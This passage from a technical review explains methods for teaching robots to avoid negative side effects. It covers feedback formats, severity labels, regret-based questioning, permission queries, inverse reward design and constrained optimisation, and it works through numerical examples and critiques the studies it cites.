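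The simulated answers were always correct, which probably favors corrections most, because a mistaken correction gives the wrong penalty to nearly every action in a state, while a mistaken approval affects only one action. Needing the fewest answers also doesn't mean that corrections take the least work, since somebody has to watch the robot from start to finish, even if she only interrupts it twice.

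### Mixing formats

If every format has a weakness, a robot could use several. In the first version of their paper, Anand and Saisubramanian used simulated answers to compare single formats and pairs of formats. Corrections again reduced damage with the fewest answers. Approval, ranking and demonstrations all worked better when combined with corrections.

Whether it was better to start with demonstrations or corrections depended on the task. When a robot had to push a box past hazard zones, demonstrations followed by corrections led to less damage on a small feedback budget than the reverse order. When a robot could not reach its goal without breaking vases, starting with corrections worked better.

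Approval with severity labels did about as well as plain approval. This is surprising because two of the three tasks in this comparison involved unavoidable damage of differing severity, where labels should help most. Both kinds of approval needed many answers, so the robots may not have seen enough labels to tell mild damage from severe.

### Choosing where to ask and how

The best order of formats differs from task to task, so Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose the format as it learns. In their method, adaptive feedback selection, the robot picks a batch of states to ask about, called critical states, and then one format for the whole batch. It repeats both steps until the budget for questions runs out.

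To find critical states, the robot groups states with similar features, for example all states with a vase on a carpet. It asks about at least one state from each group. In later rounds it asks more about groups where its predictions disagreed with the person's answers. It measures the disagreement in a state with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(l) · log(p(l) / q(l)),

where l runs over the three labels "none", "mild" and "severe". Here p(l) is the share of actions in that state to which the person's answers give label l, and q(l) is the share for which the robot had predicted it.

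Suppose a state has four possible actions. The robot predicted that all four were harmless, so its shares are 1, 0 and 0. The person's answers then show that one action is severe, so the shares become 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The gap between the prediction and the answers makes the state and others like it worth asking about. The formula as written gives an infinite divergence, because it divides 0.25 by 0. In practice a program has to replace the zeros with a small probability, and the divergence depends on the value chosen. It is about 0.60 with 0.01 and about 1.17 with 0.001.

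A more serious problem with comparing shares is that they don't show which action causes the damage. If the robot predicts severe damage from moving left when moving right actually causes it, both sets of shares are 0.75, 0 and 0.25, and the divergence is zero despite the error. The method can also use the divergence to decide when to stop asking questions. In simulations, this rule reduced the number of questions and led to about as little damage as using the full budget, so the problem may be rare in practice.

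The robot then chooses the format with the highest value of

ψ / (V · C) + √(log t / n).

Here ψ is the probability that the person answers a question in this format, C is the effort it takes, t is the number of the current round and n is how often the robot has already received an answer in this format. V is the disagreement that remains after the robot has learned from the answers, so dividing by it favours formats from which the robot learns well. The paper calls V the information gain, although a smaller V is better.

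For example, suppose that in the tenth round approval has ψ = 0.9, C = 1 and V = 0.36, and corrections have ψ = 0.8, C = 2 and V = 0.2. The first term is 2.5 for approval and 2 for corrections. If the robot has received eight approvals and only one correction, the second term adds about 0.5 to approval and 1.5 to corrections, so the robot asks for a correction. The second term keeps the robot from settling on one format too early.

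In three simulated tasks, adaptive selection did as well as or better than simpler rules, such as always choosing the easiest format. According to the paper, it did so without a substantial loss of task performance, but the results from a simulated city don't fit that description well. There, the cost of reaching the goal was 36 for a robot that ignored side effects, 51 for a robot that knew all the true penalties, and about 65 for the robot with adaptive selection. The fully informed robot also did the least damage, so the additional cost of roughly 14 brought no benefit. In the other two tasks, the cost with adaptive selection was close to that of the fully informed robot.

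### A study with a robot arm and 30 people

Thirty people aged 18 to 72 then taught a real robot arm in sessions of about an hour. The arm had to carry a plush toy and a rigid box to two bins on the other side of a table without hitting the objects in between. Anand and Saisubramanian decided in advance that a collision was severe if the rigid box hit something fragile, such as a glass vase, and mild if the box hit something sturdy or the toy hit something fragile.

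Participants first practised four formats and rated how likely they would be to answer in each and how much effort it took. These ratings supplied ψ and C. Each participant then trained the robot four times, using a different method of choosing questions each time. One was an earlier method by Ghosal and colleagues (2023), which chooses formats by how reliably a person seems to answer in them.

| How the robot chose its questions | Mean penalty | Standard error | Workload, 1 to 7 |
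|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 3.83 | 1.21 | 2.34 |
| Earlier method | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.64 |
| Demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 | 2.56 |
| Adaptive format, random states | 11.55 | 1.57 | 2.26 |

Adaptive selection differs from each of the last two methods by more than three standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Asking about random states did at least as much harm as using a single format, which suggests that the choice of states matters as much as the choice of format.

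The difference of 1.17 between adaptive selection and the earlier method is much less convincing. It is about one standard error, and a difference of that size often arises by chance. The paper presents it as support for the hypothesis that adaptive selection causes fewer side effects, but gives no significance test for the penalties.

The standard errors also show that the two methods fail differently. The earlier method's standard error of zero means that all 30 participants got a robot with a penalty of exactly 5, the penalty for one mild collision. With adaptive selection, the standard error of 1.21 implies a standard deviation of about 6.6. Penalties can't be negative, so a spread that wide around a mean of 3.83 is possible only if some participants got a robot with a penalty above 5. Someone with a valuable vase on the table might prefer the robot that always causes one mild collision.

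Approval was the easiest format, with a mean workload of 2.11, and demonstrations were the hardest, with 2.62, the only significant difference between formats. Both scores are low on the scale, so no format was a burden for an hour, though that may change after a month of use. Among the four methods, the only significant difference in workload was that random states felt easier than the earlier method, so there is little support for the claim that adaptive selection saves effort.

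Participants rated the robot with adaptive selection as more competent than the robots in the last two rows of the table, but they were less impressed by its questions. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), they gave 3.14 to the statement that it asked about the states they thought important, and 3.79 to the statement that its formats suited them. Both ratings are below the midpoint of 4, though the paper presents them as a sign that the questions matched people's preferences.

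None of the four formats in this study included severity labels. Participants could reject an action or replace it, but they could not mark a collision as mild, and the conversion rule treats a rejected action of unknown severity as severe. The study shows that people without special training can teach a robot arm where not to go, but it did not test whether they can use the labels "mild" and "severe" consistently, or whether a robot would behave better if they did.

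### The numbers behind the labels

The researchers still choose a number, even though the people who answer these questions don't state one. Saisubramanian and colleagues set k to the largest penalty in the problem, which they know because they designed it. In a real house, somebody would have to decide how bad the worst possible damage is before setting k.

Anand and Saisubramanian likewise chose the values 0, 5 and 10 themselves, and weighted the task and the side-effect penalty equally. In their simulations each move carries a penalty of 1, so the robot will make up to five extra moves to avoid one case of mild damage. No one asked the participants about this exchange rate between time and damage.

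This choice alone can determine which of the three routes the robot takes. With the same labels from the owner, penalties of 3 and 6 would lead it to take route A, and penalties of 10 and 20 would lead it to take route C.

Labels also hide differences within a category. A ruined carpet and a ruined heirloom may both be labeled "severe", although the owner would wait ten times as long to save the heirloom. More categories would help, but each would need its own penalty.

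Even so, labels save a lot of work. Two numbers cover the whole house, and the owner can check them by watching which detours the robot takes. If the conversion is wrong, changing those two numbers corrects every penalty at once, which is easier than repairing hundreds of inconsistent answers.

### Penalties from interruptions

A robot can also learn, without asking anything, from the fact that a person stepped in. In *Res-HIL*, published in September 2026, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues used this to train a robot arm on tasks such as putting a peg in a hole. The robot started with a policy that imitated 20 human demonstrations and then learned small corrections to it. A person took over the controls when the arm seemed about to fail, damage something or get irrecoverably stuck.

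After each takeover, the robot applies penalties to the three actions just before it: 0.05 for the last action, 0.03 for the one before it and 0.018 for the earliest. Earlier actions get smaller penalties because they are less certain to have contributed to the problem. Only the first two takeovers in each attempt count, so that frequent takeovers don't produce a total penalty so large that the reward for success hardly matters.

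The robot gets 10 for success and −2 for failure. Iavorskaia and colleagues chose the penalty by hand, relative to the task reward, to discourage the behaviour without overwhelming the reward for success. One takeover lowers the reward by 0.098 in total, and failing instead of succeeding lowers it by 12, so one failure is as bad as about 122 takeovers, ignoring discounting and the limit of two. Probably no one would give that ratio if asked how bad it is when the arm nearly breaks something.

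The penalty helped the robot learn. On the easier peg task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, success was 92% when the researchers ended training after 30 minutes, and a person still had to step in regularly. Copying the person's movements helped more than the penalty did. When the robot no longer learned this way, it reached only 20% success.

In another task, the arm had to insert a lid one edge first, because pushing it straight through the opening could damage the parts, a side effect of sorts. A competing method, which learned the whole task from the same demonstrations and from human takeovers, got the lid through in every test but pushed it straight through in 16% of them. The arm trained with Res-HIL always inserted it one edge first. The two methods differ in several ways, so the penalty may not be the reason.

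Takeovers are a poor measure of severity, because a person grabs the controls in the same way whether the arm is about to scratch a table or smash a vase. If the person reacts late, the robot may also penalise harmless actions, because the arm acts seven times a second and the three penalised actions cover less than half a second.

### Labels for whole runs

All the formats so far attach a penalty to single actions, but some damage only matters when it adds up. A passenger might not mind if a car splashes through one puddle, but might object if it keeps doing it all the way home.

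In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) label each complete run "none", "mild" or "severe". In their box-pushing task, a run is mild if the robot dirties up to a quarter of the rug and severe if it dirties more. In their driving task, a run is mild if the car drives fast through puddles for more than a quarter of the route with no pedestrians nearby, and severe if it splashes a pedestrian.

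To predict the label of a new run, the program learns a finite state controller, which is a small set of nodes with rules for moving between them. After every action, the program checks a few facts, such as whether the car is in a puddle, whether it is driving fast and whether pedestrians are nearby. It then moves to another node or stays at the current one. The current node serves as a memory of the run so far, and the final node determines the predicted label.

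The controllers needed few examples. In box-pushing, the program learned from 75 labelled runs and predicted the labels of 305 others with 67% accuracy using four nodes and 91% using eight. In driving, 300 runs were enough for an accuracy of about 89% with seven nodes. But a designer had to choose the relevant facts beforehand, and a controller that doesn't check for pedestrians can't learn that splashing them is severe.

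When the robot plans, it tracks the current node along with the ordinary state, so its plans account for how much damage it has already done. The owner states how often she would tolerate mild and severe runs and how much task performance she would give up, instead of setting a penalty for each label.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the strictest case, with no tolerance for either. In box-pushing, a robot that ignored side effects caused severe damage in about 95% of runs. The new method caused none in 10,000 simulated runs when it was allowed to lose 20% of task performance. It found no solution when the allowed loss was 15%, although 15% was enough to avoid all damage in driving.

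The earlier method of Saisubramanian and colleagues did badly in the same tests, even with a perfect model of the side effects. In most of the box-pushing tests, it caused severe damage about as often as the robot that ignored side effects. One reason is that it treats each action separately, so it can't track the total damage. It also divides the allowed loss of performance among individual states, so it can't use the whole allowance on one precaution that greatly lowers performance, such as wrapping the box. In two tiny box-pushing layouts where damage depended only on single actions, the second flaw alone made it fail. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from labelling whole runs.

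In these experiments, a program assigned the labels using the researchers' definitions. Real owners would have to decide for themselves where mild damage ends, and probably wouldn't always put the boundary at a quarter of the rug. A run that dirties 26% of the rug also gets the same label as one that ruins all of it. If the robot can't avoid a severe run, or has already dirtied a quarter of the rug by accident, the label gives it no reason to spare the rest.

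## Narrowing the penalty down by comparisons and yes-or-no questions

With severity labels, somebody still has to assign numbers to "mild" and "severe". A robot can instead leave the penalties unknown and ask only questions whose answers could change what it does.

On the three routes across a room, which take 10, 14 and 22 steps, route B is best exactly when the penalty m for its mild stain is below 8 steps and the penalty s for the severe stain on route A exceeds m by more than 4. Two questions settle this:

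- Would you accept 8 more steps to avoid a mild stain?
- Would you accept 4 more steps to have a mild stain in place of a severe one?

The owner's true penalties are 10 for the severe stain and 5 for the mild one. She says no to the first question, because a mild stain is only as bad as 5 steps, and yes to the second, because the severe stain is 5 steps worse than the mild one. The robot takes route B. It still doesn't know her exact penalties, since 300 and 7 would fit her answers as well as 10 and 5 do, but the difference doesn't affect which route is best in this room.

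Route C would be best if she said yes to both questions, and route A would be best if she said no to both. The robot would need to ask a third question only if she said yes and then no, because A and C would then both be better than B. It would ask whether she would accept 12 more steps to avoid a severe stain.

A house has far more than three routes, so the robot also needs a way to work out which questions matter.

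### Asking whether a penalty is at least a given size

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) starts with an upper and a lower limit on the reward for every action in every state. The robot then asks questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?" A yes raises the lower limit to b, and a no lowers the upper limit to b.

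If the owner finds this as hard as stating a number, the robot can instead ask her to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. To learn whether a mild stain is worse than an 8-step delay, it could offer her either a certain mild stain or a 40% chance of a 20-step delay. If she minds delays in proportion to their length and probability, she will choose the gamble only if the stain is worse than an 8-step delay.

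Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret to decide what to do with the remaining uncertainty. Let 𝓡 be the set of reward functions that fit the answers so far, and V_r(π) the value of policy π under reward function r. They define, in three stages:

R(π, r) = max V_r(π′) − V_r(π), over all policies π′

MR(π) = max R(π, r), over all r in 𝓡

MMR = min MR(π), over all policies π

R is the regret of π under r, MR is its largest regret under any reward function in 𝓡, and MMR is the smallest MR of any policy. If the robot follows the policy with this smallest MR, no other policy can be better by more than MMR, whichever reward function in 𝓡 is true. Once MMR reaches zero, the robot has a provably optimal policy and can stop asking questions.

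The robot asks about a reward that is still very uncertain and that affects either its current policy or the alternative policy that could outperform it by the most. It asks whether the reward is above the midpoint of the remaining range, so either answer halves the range.

Suppose the owner in the three-route example is sure only that the severe penalty is between 0 and 24 steps and the mild one between 0 and 12. The table shows how the method proceeds if the robot must commit to a single route.

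| Question | Answer | Range for s | Range for m | Route with the smallest worst-case regret | That regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 to 24 | 0 to 12 | C | 12 |
| Is the severe penalty at least 12? | No | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 | A | 8 |
| Is the mild penalty at least 6? | No | 0 to 12 | 0 to 6 | A | 8 |
| Is the severe penalty at least 6? | Yes | 6 to 12 | 0 to 6 | B | 4 |
| Is the severe penalty at least 9? | Yes | 9 to 12 | 0 to 6 | B | 1 |

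After four answers, the robot knows that route B is at most 1 step worse than the best route. It needs another five questions to prove that B is the best, for a total of nine, whereas asking about the routes directly takes only two. Asking about one penalty at a time is slower because the choice between A and B depends on the difference between the two penalties.

Regan and Boutilier tested their method on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, and a program answered the questions truthfully. On average, the robot had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100. By then the ranges of the rewards still had 68% of their original total width. A simpler rule that always asked about the widest range cut the total width to 16% but reduced regret more slowly, because many of its questions narrowed rewards that didn't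 matter for the decision.

In a second test, the task was to divide computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the rewards.

Even so, 100 questions is a lot to ask of a person for a problem with ten states. Regan and Boutilier also acknowledge that people may confuse the immediate reward of an action with the value of what it leads to. They suggest asking people to compare summaries of whole runs, such as counts of important events. The two questions about the routes are of this kind, because in each the person weighs a number of steps against a stain.

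### Asking for permission

A simpler question is whether the robot may change something at all. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The robot knows it may change some features and must not change others. It doesn't know about the rest, and it leaves those alone until the user gives permission.

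Many features aren't worth asking about. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. Its quickest path crosses a carpet. To avoid the carpet, it has to open a door, and it can then save time by moving one of two boxes out of the way. The robot first plans as if it had permission for everything, and finds the path over the carpet. It then plans as if it had to keep the carpet clean, finds that it would open the door and move a box, and continues in this way until no new features appear. It doesn't need to ask about a third box and another door, because it wouldn't touch them whatever the user said.

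The robot can then ask one question about up to k features. It picks the features that minimise its worst-case regret, which here means the most it could lose by not asking about k other features instead.

In the three-route example, suppose the robot is allowed to take route C and can ask the owner about only one kind of stain. If it asks about the severe stain and she refuses, it might have saved 8 steps by asking about the mild one. If it asks about the mild stain and she refuses, it might have saved 12 steps by asking about the severe one. The robot asks about the severe stain because its possible loss is smaller that way. If the owner would allow only mild stains, she refuses, and the robot takes route C, the route she likes least.

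This happens because the method assumes that the answers are independent, so it allows for an owner who accepts severe stains but not mild ones. If the method ruled out such owners, the robot could lose at most 4 steps by asking about the mild stain, so it would ask and take route B.

Permission is also a crude substitute for a penalty, because it gives a stain a penalty of zero. An owner who would accept a mild stain to save 8 steps, but not to save 1, can't correctly say whether to permit it unless she knows how many steps the robot would save.

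Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a small grid with ten carpets. Their method always found a question with the smallest possible worst-case regret. A faster method that builds the question greedily did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few features, but did worse when there were many relevant features to choose from.

That method can only improve on a policy the robot already knows to be safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same researchers consider a robot that has no such policy and must ask the user questions until it finds one or proves that none exists. The robot starts with an estimate of how likely the user is to allow each feature to change, and asks about one feature at a time.

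Suppose a robot has two ways to reach a goal. Both go through a closed door, after which one crosses a rug and the other requires moving a box. The user allows the door with probability 0.5, and the rug and the box with probability 0.6 each. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, while starting with the rug or the box takes 2.24. Although the user is less likely to allow the door, a refusal rules out both ways, so the robot can stop.

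The researchers prioritize questions about features like the door, where a single answer rules many policies in or out. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, where a program again gave the answers, their selection rules needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy.

### Comparing whole policies

Permission questions can't reveal how much a user cares about one thing compared with another. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) finds this out by asking users to choose between two policies. The paper assumes that a policy has an expected score on each of k objectives and that its value to the user is a weighted sum of these scores. The robot knows the scores and uses the user's choices to find the weights.

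A choice between two policies shows only which one the user prefers. To measure how strongly she prefers it without asking for a number, the robot mixes the preferred policy with doing nothing, which has a value of zero. Suppose she prefers policy 1 to policy 2. The robot asks her to compare policy 2 with a mixture that follows policy 1 half the time and does nothing otherwise. If she prefers the mixture, the robot lowers the share of policy 1, and if she prefers policy 2, the robot raises it. If she has no preference between the two when the share is 60%, policy 2 is worth about 60% as much to her as policy 1.

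Each ratio gives one equation for the unknown weights. With enough policies whose scores differ in different ways, the robot can solve for all the weights, up to a common factor that doesn't affect which policy is best.

The number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to k · log(k/ε), where k is the number of objectives and ε is the smallest difference in value that the user can notice. For a given k, the value she loses by following the resulting policy instead of her best one is at most proportional to ε^(1/3). This guarantee is fairly weak, because she would have to notice differences a thousand times smaller to reduce the limit on her loss tenfold, and asking her more questions can't make her notice smaller differences. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better limit is possible.

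Few people could judge a policy from a list of states and actions, so the robot describes each policy with at most k + 1 example runs and their probabilities. Weighted by those probabilities, the runs have exactly the same average scores as the full policy. A random sample could easily leave out rare events such as crashes, which may be what a user cares about most. In one of the paper's examples, a car to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and 3 hours when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour.

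The method doesn't quite fit side effects, because it assumes that every objective is something good and that doing nothing scores zero on all of them. A designer could count a clean rug as a gain instead of a stain as a loss, but then a robot that does nothing would score above zero, because it leaves the rug clean. The results are also mathematical proofs that assume users always answer in line with their weights. People may answer less reliably when asked whether they prefer a stain or a robot that does its job on 60% of days.

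### Treating a stated penalty as evidence

An owner may already have stated some penalties. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a stated reward as evidence about what its designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava when she writes the reward, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that took the reward literally would drive straight through any lava it came across.

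The designer could have added any penalty for lava without changing the robot's behaviour in the places she was thinking of. So the robot shouldn't conclude from her reward that lava is harmless.

The method expresses this reasoning with Bayes' rule. It assumes that a designer is more likely to state a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true reward, in the environment she designed it for. If w stands for the true reward, then

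P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(λ · V_w) / Z(w).

P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand, and V_w is the value, measured by w, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the designer's environment. The number λ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have stated, so it accounts for how good the alternatives were.

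Suppose the owner of the three routes states penalties of 10 and 5, which lead the robot to take route B. The robot considers three possible pairs of true penalties, all equally likely at first. Let λ be 1, and suppose she could have stated any of three rewards, each leading to a different route.

| Possible true penalties (severe, mild) | Totals for A, B and C | Probability after her statement |
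|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 20, 19, 22 | 40% |
| 11 and 1 | 21, 15, 22 | 57% |
| 3 and 2 | 13, 16, 22 | 3% |

Her statement nearly rules out penalties of 3 and 2, because they would make route A the best. It doesn't favour the pair she stated. If her true penalties were 11 and 1, any other route would be much worse than B, so the model assigns a higher probability to her choosing a reward that leads to B. The robot therefore learns about as much from her numbers as from her answers to the two questions. This is sensible if she adjusted the numbers until the robot behaved well, but it wastes information if she thought carefully about each one.

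Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot act on what it has learned by drawing a sample of possible reward functions and looking for a path that does well under the worst of them. They point out that maximising the average reward would ignore the uncertainty, since it is the same as planning with the average of the possible reward functions.

The experiments used a simulated grid with no lava in the designer's environment and 5% lava in the test environment. When the robot could recognise each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that followed the designer's reward literally often crossed it. The method still worked when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings and the designer's reward was a weighted sum of them. It did less well when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the familiar types of terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava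 for the target.

This method needs only the reward the owner has already written. But a pessimistic robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things she would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that the robot will need to ask follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on their model, and assumes only that the robot can start with a probability for each possible true reward and approximately update those probabilities.

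In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer states a separate reward for each environment, and the robot combines them as evidence about a single true reward. Suppose the same stains occur in a second room, where the three routes take 10, 13 and 17 steps, and the clean route is best under the owner's true penalties. If she states a reward that leads the robot to take that route, it can infer that the mild penalty is above 4. The first room already showed that this penalty is below 8, so the two stated rewards together place it between 4 and 8, assuming that both led to the right route.

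*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still treats a stated reward as an approximation of an unknown true one, but assumes that, given the true reward, the stated one doesn't depend on the environment. Inverse reward design instead relies on the designer having had a particular environment in mind, because the robot uses that environment to infer which parts of her reward may be wrong.

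### Wrong and inconsistent answers

Regan and Boutilier's guarantees hold only if the true reward is consistent with every answer. Suppose the owner mistakenly says the severe penalty is below 9. The robot then excludes her true value of 10 and can never recover it. If she answers everything else correctly, the robot will eventually take route A and calculate a worst-case regret of zero, although the true regret is 1. Regan and Boutilier can handle "I'm not sure" by assuming the reward is close to the number in the question, but they leave wrong answers to future work.

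Answers can also contradict each other. An owner might accept 8 extra steps to avoid a mild stain and 4 extra steps to leave a mild stain instead of a severe one, but refuse 12 extra steps to avoid a severe stain. The first two answers imply that avoiding a severe stain is worth 12 steps, which contradicts the third. No penalties fit all three answers, so a method that assumes every answer is correct rules out every possible penalty.

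A more forgiving approach assumes that people compare the true values of the options with some random error. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) makes this assumption, and argues that comparisons are easier for people than scores and usually more consistent over time. Suppose the owner judges how bad each option is with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 step. She then answers the first of the two questions wrongly about 2% of the time, and the second about 24%.

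The second question is harder because its options differ by only 1 step, while those of the first differ by 3. For the same reason, a mistake on the second question does less harm. It leads to route A, with a regret of 1, while a mistake on the first leads to route C, with a regret of 3. Asking the second question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of a mistake from 24% to about 15%, if she doesn't just repeat her earlier answer.

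Repetition doesn't help if people make the same error each time. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse this problem for an agent that learns over K runs. After each run, M sources, such as different people, say whether they prefer it to a run of a fixed reference policy. The agent doesn't know the gap between each source's probability of preferring a run and an ideal judge's, but each source's gaps add up to at most ω over the K runs.

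Shi and colleagues' method has a total regret of roughly √(K/M) + ω, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With K = 10,000 runs, M = 4 sources and ω = 20, the regret is 50 + 20 = 70, and with 100 sources it falls to 10 + 20 = 30. Adding sources reduces the effect of random errors but not of consistent ones, and they prove that no method can avoid this. They also construct a case in which an agent that pools all the answers and treats them as correct has a regret of about ω√K, which is 2,000 with these numbers.

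The guarantee is useful only if ω stays small, but a person whose answers are off by 2 percentage points in every comparison has an ω of 200 after 10,000 runs. The analysis also assumes one right answer for everybody, while two members of a household may have different penalties.

Inverse reward design allows for mistakes through λ, but it also treats them as random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list biased designers as a problem for future work. They did not test their method with people, so it is unclear how well it models the mistakes people make when writing rewards.

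### Side effects missing from the list

A robot can ask about a side effect only if it can represent that side effect. Under the permission method, the robot sensibly leaves every unfamiliar feature alone by default, but this doesn't protect features missing from its description of the world. Inverse reward design has a similar limit. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would match what the designer wants, and the method could fail.

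Comparing whole routes can account for an effect that nobody listed, if the owner sees or imagines everything that happens on each route. With the sleeping baby beside route B again, the true totals are 20 for A, 23 for B and 22 for C. If the robot shows the owner the routes in pairs, she prefers A to both B and C, and C to B. The robot correctly takes route A, even though it has no information about the baby.

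The robot also wrongly concludes that a mild stain is worse than 8 steps, because the only differences it knows of between B and C are 8 steps and a mild stain. In another room with no baby, it would take an 8-step detour to avoid a stain that is only as bad as 5 steps. If it had asked in the abstract whether she would accept 8 more steps to avoid a mild stain, it would have learned the right penalty but woken the baby. Asking about actual routes is therefore safer for a single decision, while asking about side effects in general is better for learning penalties that the robot will use elsewhere.

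### Computation in large problems

Choosing good questions can take a lot of computing. Regan and Boutilier's exact method solves an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, which is feasible only for small problems. An approximation had an average error well under 10% in their tests and took less than 3 seconds per calculation in the problem with 900 rewards.

The first permission method may have to make a new plan for every combination of relevant features. Ten features have 1,024 combinations and twenty have over a million, although the method can often skip most of them. In the 2020 tests, finding the best question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, while the researchers' rules were much faster. For a larger grid with 40 carpets, the researchers limited the search for relevant features to 5 seconds, and their approach still needed fewer questions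 than the other rules they tried. Such shortcuts can make the questions worse, but they don't lead to forbidden side effects because the robot still changes only what it has permission to change.

Computing Z(w) exactly in inverse reward design would require the robot to plan its behaviour for every reward the designer could have stated, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a sample of rewards or a simpler formula instead.

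Shao and colleagues do most of the computing before anyone answers a question. If all the robots worked in the same environment, a manufacturer could therefore prepare the policies once, and each household would only have to compare them. But homes have different floor plans, so in practice each robot would have to repeat much of the computing.

Severity labels could make all of this easier because they leave only two penalties unknown. A few questions about routes could then determine those penalties closely enough to choose a policy, though the owner would also have to answer the labelling questions.

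## Limits and priorities in place of a penalty

An owner may not know how many extra steps a clean rug is worth, but still know that she would accept up to two stains per delivery, or a delivery that takes up to five minutes longer than necessary. The first number is a limit on side effects, and the second is a slack, the loss of task performance she allows so that the robot can reduce the damage. Neither is a penalty, although the robot's calculations tend to involve one anyway.

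### Doing the task within a limit

In the discussion of thresholds, T(π) stood for the expected task reward of a policy π, and N(π) for the expected number of side effects it causes. A robot with a penalty p maximises T(π) − p · N(π). A robot with a limit d has a different problem:

maximise T(π) subject to N(π) ≤ d.

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process and call the limit a constraint. A problem can have several limits. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, set one for each severity label. For the three routes across a room, the owner could allow no severe stains and at most one mild stain, without saying how bad either kind is. These limits rule out route A, which takes 10 steps but leaves a severe stain. The robot then takes route B, with 14 steps and a mild stain, because it is faster than the clean route C, with 22.

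Researchers often discount side effects as well as rewards. Later stains then count less, so a robot on a long job can leave more than two stains and still meet a limit of two. The examples below don't use discounting unless stated otherwise.

In a small problem, a computer can find the best policy exactly. Srivastava and colleagues solve for the occupancy frequencies, the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. Task reward and side effects are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem is a linear program, which existing solvers handle efficiently. In each state, the robot then picks actions in proportion to their frequencies, so the best policy may be partly random.

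In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed limits as the standard way to describe safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm. Their example is a robot that works with people and should never injure anyone while it explores. Alongside the paper, OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for comparing how well algorithms avoid serious mistakes while learning.

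### A penalty that adjusts itself

Robots that learn by trial and error usually approach a limit gradually, with the help of a number λ called the Lagrange multiplier. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, which in the notation used here is

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of T(π) − λ · (N(π) − d).

If a policy breaks the limit, N(π) − d is positive, and a large enough λ makes the expression as low as one likes. If a policy keeps to the limit, the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals T(π). The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the one with the highest T(π) within the limit.

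For any given λ, the part λ · d is the same for every policy. The robot can ignore it and maximise T(π) − λ · N(π), which is the familiar objective with a penalty of λ for each side effect. After improving its policy a little, it updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (N(π) − d)).

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. The multiplier rises when the robot causes more side effects than the limit allows and falls when it causes fewer.

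Suppose the owner's only limit is no severe stains, η is 1.5, and the robot updates λ after every delivery. The robot starts with λ = 0 and takes route A. Each delivery exceeds the limit by one severe stain, so λ rises to 1.5, then 3, then 4.5. The robot now scores route A at 14.5 steps and route B at 14, because mild stains don't count towards this limit. It switches to B, and λ stays at 4.5. The owner's penalty for a severe stain is 10, but any λ above 4 is high enough in this room, and 4.5 was the first such value the robot tried.

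Turner and colleagues also raised a penalty weight during training, but on a fixed schedule that didn't depend on how much damage the agent was doing. A multiplier changes in response to the damage, so nobody has to guess the final weight. The drawback is that λ can rise only after the robot breaks the limit. Three severe stains do no harm in a simulator, but if the robot learns in somebody's living room, this simple method doesn't achieve what Ray and colleagues wanted.

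### A route that no penalty selects

So far, the limit has led to a policy that some penalty would also have produced, but that isn't always the case. In a different room, all stains are equally bad and the robot can choose between a fast, a middle and a clean route.

| Route | Steps | Stains | Total with a penalty of 1 | Total with a penalty of 3⅓ | Total with a penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
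| Fast | 10 | 3 | 13 | 20 | 34 |
| Middle | 17 | 2 | 19 | 23.7 | 33 |
| Clean | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The middle route is better than the fast one only if the penalty is above 7, and better than the clean one only if the penalty is below 1.5, so no penalty makes it the best of the three. But with a limit of two stains, a robot that has to pick one route and keep to it will take the middle one.

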